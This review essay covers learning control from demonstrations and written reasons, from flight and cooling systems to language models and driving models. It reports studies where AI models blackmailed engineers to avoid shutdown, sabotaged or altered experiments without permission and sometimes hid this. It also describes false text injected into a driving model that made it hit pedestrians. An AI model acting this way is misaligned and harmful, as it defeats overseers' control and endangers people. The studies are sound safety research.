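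*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 study in which Sammut, Donald Michie and two colleagues recorded three people each flying the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. The recordings contained about 90,000 events in total. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and trained four decision trees for each stage, one per control. The resulting autopilot flew more smoothly than the pilots it learned from, because the training pruned away many of their slips and corrections. Michie had found this "clean-up effect" in earlier work.

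The log recorded each action but not what prompted it. To allow for reaction time, the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, but a pilot often prepares a response before anything happens. The clones could also fail completely in situations outside the recorded range. Bain and Sammut attribute these failures to the clones having no representation of what each action was meant to achieve.

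In a method that Stirling developed in 1995, the expert supplies some of the missing information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expert estimates how strongly each control influences each output. These estimates play a similar role to b, the value in the two-plant example that a log of steady operation may not reveal. A program then uses the estimates to choose a control for each goal, including when some controls have failed. The method controlled a simulated steel rolling mill and a simulated aircraft.

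### Cooling data centres

Data centres are attractive places to try learned control because cooling uses much of their electricity and sensors record it in detail. In 2016, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a neural network's recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this claim because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it.

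*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a later project in which the controller deliberately varied the controls of a large commercial data centre. It varied them randomly within safe limits to learn a linear model of the centre, then used the model to plan fan speeds and water flow. Such random variation is close to what the theory of test signals recommends. The review calls the resulting control safe and cost-effective.

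DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane later ran live experiments at two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%, which are the companies' own figures. It lists learning from past data and staying within constraints among the main difficulties.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy offline in a simulator, using sensor records and simulated conditions that the buildings haven't yet experienced. Meta's engineers were concerned that learning online could let servers overheat. A simulator can fill gaps in the log, but only as accurately as it models the building.

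Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained on logs from two server rooms in a Chinese data centre, without exploration or a simulator. The logs, recorded while conventional controllers ran the cooling units, covered a narrow range of actions. In one two-day sample, several fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods.

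Their method chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2-\ell_{\text{sym}}$$

Here Q is the estimated future reward, which favours low energy use and penalises high temperatures. The second term keeps the policy close to the logged action a, as in behaviour cloning. The third term uses the principle from physics that the model's predictions forwards and backwards in time should cancel out. This physical knowledge makes up for some of the missing variation, but it can't guarantee that the model has learned the right response to every control.

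The site's operator first let the policy control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. The researchers measured the cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use, and compared it with two days of conventional control in early May 2024:

| Units under the learned policy | Dates of test | Reduction, room A | Reduction, room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–9 May | 15–18% | 14% |
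| 6 | 23–29 September | 16% | 16% |
| All | Late October to mid-November | 21% | 20% |

The May tests are the fairest comparison. The largest savings came in autumn, so a change of season may explain part of them. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at 80% speed uses about half the power. But the policy saved fan power partly by using slightly more cold water, and the measure leaves out the chillers that supply it, so the saving for the whole building could be smaller than the table suggests.

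The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded its safety limit, which was 25°C in a 14-day test. If violations occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as about one a month, at 95% confidence. The company that supported the trial also helped fund it and supplied some of the researchers.

Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods at a small test site with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the other methods used little energy but let the temperature exceed the limit. One of these was conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, so pessimism alone did not keep the servers cool enough.

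The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from working sites has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### Burning coal more efficiently

Coal-fired power stations allow less exploration, because a bad setting can disrupt the whole unit. For *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on one to two years of operators' logs from each plant. The logs covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, such as air valves. The policy did not interact with the plant during training.

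DeepThermal learns a simulator from the same logs, then trains a policy on both real and simulated data. It discards simulated steps if small changes to the inputs would greatly change the simulator's prediction. Of the steps it keeps, it lowers the reward for those far from the logged data. It also estimates breaches of load, pressure and temperature limits separately from the reward, and penalises the policy for them.

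The two-plant example shows why the first filter isn't enough by itself. Suppose we add independent noise of variance 1 to both x and u. The prediction's variance is 1.2² + 1² = 2.44 in the correct model, but only 0.3² = 0.09 in the false model, in which the controls do nothing. The false model therefore passes the filter more easily. The second filter gives some protection because it penalises combinations of x and u that the operators never used.

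In the live tests, human operators adjusted the plant according to the policy's recommendations. At a power station in Nanning, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three loads, within about an hour. The researchers estimate that a gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

These gains are large enough to matter, but the evidence for them is weak. Each test lasted 1 to 1.5 hours and compared the plant with its own starting point, so ordinary drift could account for some of the change. The reported figures are also the highest gains, not the averages. The system came from the technology company JD, which employed most of the researchers. They report that four power stations have used it.

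### Start-ups and reactors

A plant's readings vary much more during startups and product changes than in steady operation, so logs of these periods may contain more information about how the plant responds. People still carry out many of these transitions. *HOFLON* (2025) describes a method that learns from past transitions and then searches for better actions within the range they covered. In case studies of a polymer reactor and a paper machine, the method did better on average than the best transition in the historical data.

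Such a search may favour actions with few examples, because their estimated value can be too high by chance. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), addresses this risk with a value estimate that includes its own uncertainty, but tests it only in a simulator.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from historical logs and then from further experience on the column. According to the survey, process engineers have made little use of methods for evaluating a new policy from old logs before deploying it.

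In a simulated nuclear reactor, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, tested whether a close copy of a safe controller is also safe. Their expert was an optimisation program that adjusts the boron in the reactor's water as demand for electricity changes. It must keep the distribution of power along the core within a strict limit. They trained clones on 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, added 100 more runs with DAgger, and tested each clone on 1,000 new runs:

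| Design of clone | Average difference from the expert's actions | Unsafe runs, clone alone | Unsafe runs, clone plus optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs encoded together | 0.80% | 5.9% | 0% |
| The same, but larger | 0.98% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Fast and slow variables encoded separately | 0.78% | 2.2% | 0% |
| The same, with less overlap between features | 0.68% | 4.7% | 0% |

The clone closest to the expert broke the limit about twice as often as the second closest. With 1,000 runs each, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

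In the last column, the clone only suggests a starting point from which the expert program searches for the best action. This takes about 15% less computing time than running the expert program alone. It also restores almost all of the safety, because the program checks each plan against the reactor's equations and the power limit, neither of which appears in the clone's training loss.

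## Adding written reasons to demonstrations

An engineer can write a reactor's power limit as an equation, but a bus driver's reason for slowing down is easier to put in a sentence, such as "someone might step out from behind the parked bus." Gaze recordings and marked objects can show an imitator that the parked bus matters, but with a sentence the driver can also describe a person who isn't visible. The imitator would then know to slow down beside a tall hedge too, because it could also hide someone.

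Some developers now train models on written reasons as well as actions. The most detailed results come from language models, where the demonstration and the reason are both text.

### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that language models from many developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. They measured misbehaviour with three tests, which tempt the model to serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

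They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation in the scenario. Claude generated the scenarios, which were similar to the tests, and a second model filtered the responses. This training lowered the rate only to 15%. Like the bus driver's log, the transcripts showed a lot of avoidance but much less of the reasoning behind it.

Next, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses. In the most effective version, they told it to think about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still declined every temptation, but its responses included more reasoning about ethics. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of these comparisons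 with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect at an electricity grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses what went wrong in an earlier incident, suggests ways to speed up approval, and lets the people responsible for the grid choose the threshold for requiring it. Training on three million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

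| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Assistant declines, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines with more ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the user's question | 2% |
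| Advice, without the step that rewrites the assistant's response | 19% |

The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that training on scenarios close to the tests did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fits the same pattern. It was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

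### Were the responses better in other ways?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit that conclusion, but their comparisons changed other things besides the reasons.

The paper includes one response written with the extra instructions and one written without them. Both are refusals to cheat, and both include reasons. The response written without the instructions has a single sentence about integrity and unpredictable risks. The response written with them lists several obligations and adds a plan to document the situation, object openly to an unfair rule and use the proper channels. Training a model on responses like this one therefore exposes it to a better plan as well as more reasoning.

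The rewriting step has the same problem. Claude read the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote each response to match it as closely as possible. Without this step, training on the advice dataset was barely better than no training. But the rewriting could have improved the advice, tone and honesty of the responses as well as their reasons.

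Another of their results suggests that something besides reasons also helps. Misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to be ruthless before well-aligned responses during training. The instruction changes the temptation the assistant resists, but doesn't explain why resisting is right.

A cleaner experiment would keep each action and plan fixed and vary only the explanation. One group of transcripts would include the true reason, another would include an irrelevant passage of the same length, and a third would include neither.

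Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good general behaviour because the model was trained on similar scenarios. The later models were not, so their scores are stronger evidence.

These models still fail other tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory and asked them to run an experiment that raised concerns about another model's welfare. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. The results show that a model can act on an ethical concern and still override the people in charge. They don't measure how often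 such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and tuned the scenario partly on Opus 4.5.

### Explaining the principles before the demonstrations

Reasons can be given outside the demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, in which the narration could explain a character's decisions. A large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was based on the blackmail test. The researchers aren't sure the explanations caused the drop, since any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

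Li, Wichers and colleagues ran more controlled versions of this experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. During midtraining, which comes between general training on text and training on demonstrations, the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

In their first experiment, two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, learned from the same demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

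The bus and its hazard lights pose this same problem, because a rule about either one fits every recorded pass. The explanation picks out one of the rules that fit the demonstrations. But the demonstrations can't show whether the explanation is true, since the same cheese preferences were consistent with both explanations. If someone wrongly wrote that the driver slows for hazard lights, an imitator could learn that rule just as readily.

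Li and colleagues then tested two larger models in scenarios where an AI agent with access to company email learns that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The demonstrations were conversations with one question and one answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
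| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also worked better than training on demonstrations with it. So on these tests, general explanations read beforehand helped more than reasoning attached to each example. But the spec addressed the motives that the scenarios test, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody thought to explain.

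The advantage also depends on the amount of data. With midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. For Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

One experiment comes close to separating the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving more instruction. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three had the same amount of training data. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment.

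Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is better evidence for the value of reasons than the Claude results, because the specs with subrules and those with explanations were similar in length.

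### Written causes for driving manoeuvres

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* applies the idea to driving. The model generates a sentence such as "nudge right to avoid construction barriers" and then plans a path for the next six seconds. Its training data include 700,000 video segments labelled with a decision and its causes. Annotators usually mark a moment about half a second before the driver changes course or speed. They list the possible causes visible in the preceding two seconds, and only then watch what the driver did.

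People write or check roughly a tenth of the labels, and other AI models write the rest. Nobody asks the drivers for their reasons, so each label is an informed guess. The human annotators also discard clips of unsafe or illegal driving, which keeps violations out of the part they label.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained one model on the paths alone and another on the paths with written causes. They tested both in closed loop, in 75 difficult scenarios reconstructed from real drives:

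| Measure | Paths alone | Paths with written causes |
|---|---|---|
| Drove off the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between incidents | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The written causes probably helped the car stay on the road. The table gives almost no evidence that they helped it avoid other road users, where reasons for caution should matter most. With 75 scenarios, a difference of one percentage point is less than one scenario. The other traffic also followed its recorded paths and did not react to the car.

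In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language to teach a driving model about the moments before an expert took over. They started with SimLingo, which describes what it will do and why, then plans a path. In a simulator, an expert program took over when SimLingo was about to hit something, failed to slow behind another vehicle or got stuck in traffic.

The second before each takeover contains the model's own mistake, so there is no good action to copy. Ren and colleagues, whose takeover logs had no language, had to construct better paths for this period. Gao and colleagues instead trained the model to produce a warning there, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The loss for each example was

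$$\ell=\ell_{\text{text}}+(1-m)\,\ell_{\text{action}}$$

where m is 1 in the second before a takeover and 0 otherwise. In that second, the model therefore learns what to write but gets no example of how to steer or brake. The researchers relied on its earlier training to turn the new words into different driving.

They added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, averaged over all road users the car met.

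| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Adding takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Adding more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Adding warnings before takeovers | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Adding practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Rewording the text had little effect. The early warnings gave the car about half a second more margin but hardly changed how many routes it completed. After three rounds of the full method, the success rate reached 73.73%. The car drove about as fast relative to other traffic as it had with the original model, so its safety margin didn't come only from driving slowly.

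A warning such as "stop now to avoid a collision" contains a command as well as a reason, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The warnings also start only one second before the expert takes over, when a car at 50 km/h is 14 metres from that point. They cover dangers the simulator has already detected, so a driver who slows 40 metres before a parked bus in case someone steps out would not trigger a warning if nobody did.

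### Does the stated reason control the action?

Learning to write reasons could help a model even if it doesn't use those reasons when it acts. For example, predicting the word "pedestrian" might train its network to detect pedestrians. But then the reasons it writes would be a poor guide to what it is about to do.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. Researchers can judge behavioural faithfulness by observing a model's reasons and actions. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the action to depend on the reason, which researchers can test by changing the reason and checking whether the action changes.

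Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found almost no such dependence. They trained driving models on about 50,000 examples from real traffic, with and without written reasoning. In closed-loop tests, the model trained with reasoning scored 92.38 out of 100, and the one trained without it scored 92.60. When the researchers replaced the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, that model still scored 92.17.

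A model with no camera images scored 92.54, while the reasoning model's score fell to 79.19 without the car's speed, recent path and route. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's current motion, much like a copycat policy. These results show that the models did not use their reasons, but they don't show that reasons are useless, because a test that a model can pass without images is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of reasoning.

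*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration produced nearly the same path, as long as the model had either images or its recent motion.

Other models do respond to their text, but sometimes regardless of its meaning. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted new text into ORION, a driving model whose stated intentions usually matched its actions. One passage that had accompanied braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

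Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds, and text about a pedestrian made it travel 15 metres less. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same way, but the effect was three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the later model's extra reinforcement learning, although that model also had a stronger language model and more training data.

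Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, controlled for changes in wording. If D is the average distance between two planned paths, they measured the effect of changing a reason's meaning as

$$\Delta=D(\text{changed meaning},\text{original})-D(\text{paraphrase},\text{original})$$

For Alpamayo 1.5, this came to 0.48–0.64 metres, or 14–19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. How large the figure should be is unclear, because a car shouldn't act on a sentence that contradicts what its cameras show.

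More worryingly, in the 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's own unedited statement was that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71, which is no better than chance. This measure is rough, since a bend in the road can shift the end of a path further than a small move within the lane. Another model, AutoVLA, moved in the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing its stated decision usually had little effect on its path. Its words and actions probably agreed because both followed from the same inputs.

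Rewarding good explanations can make a model's reasons match its actions even less often. When NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to improve only the quality of Alpamayo-R1's reasons, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the reason matched the path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised that share to 85%. The rate of close encounters was 6.2% with both rewards, compared with 6.9% before reinforcement learning. It fell to 3.7% only when the researchers added a reward for safety.

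A tight connection is also dangerous, because a false statement can then cause an accident. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, though it had stopped every time without the false text. The text did not override a stopped car blocking the lane, apparently because the car was too conspicuous. Because the model was trained on real roads, it may have relied less on its cameras in the simulator, so the effect could be weaker in real traffic. The researchers suggest checking the text for invented facts before it reaches the planner, or limiting its influence on decisions that affect safety.
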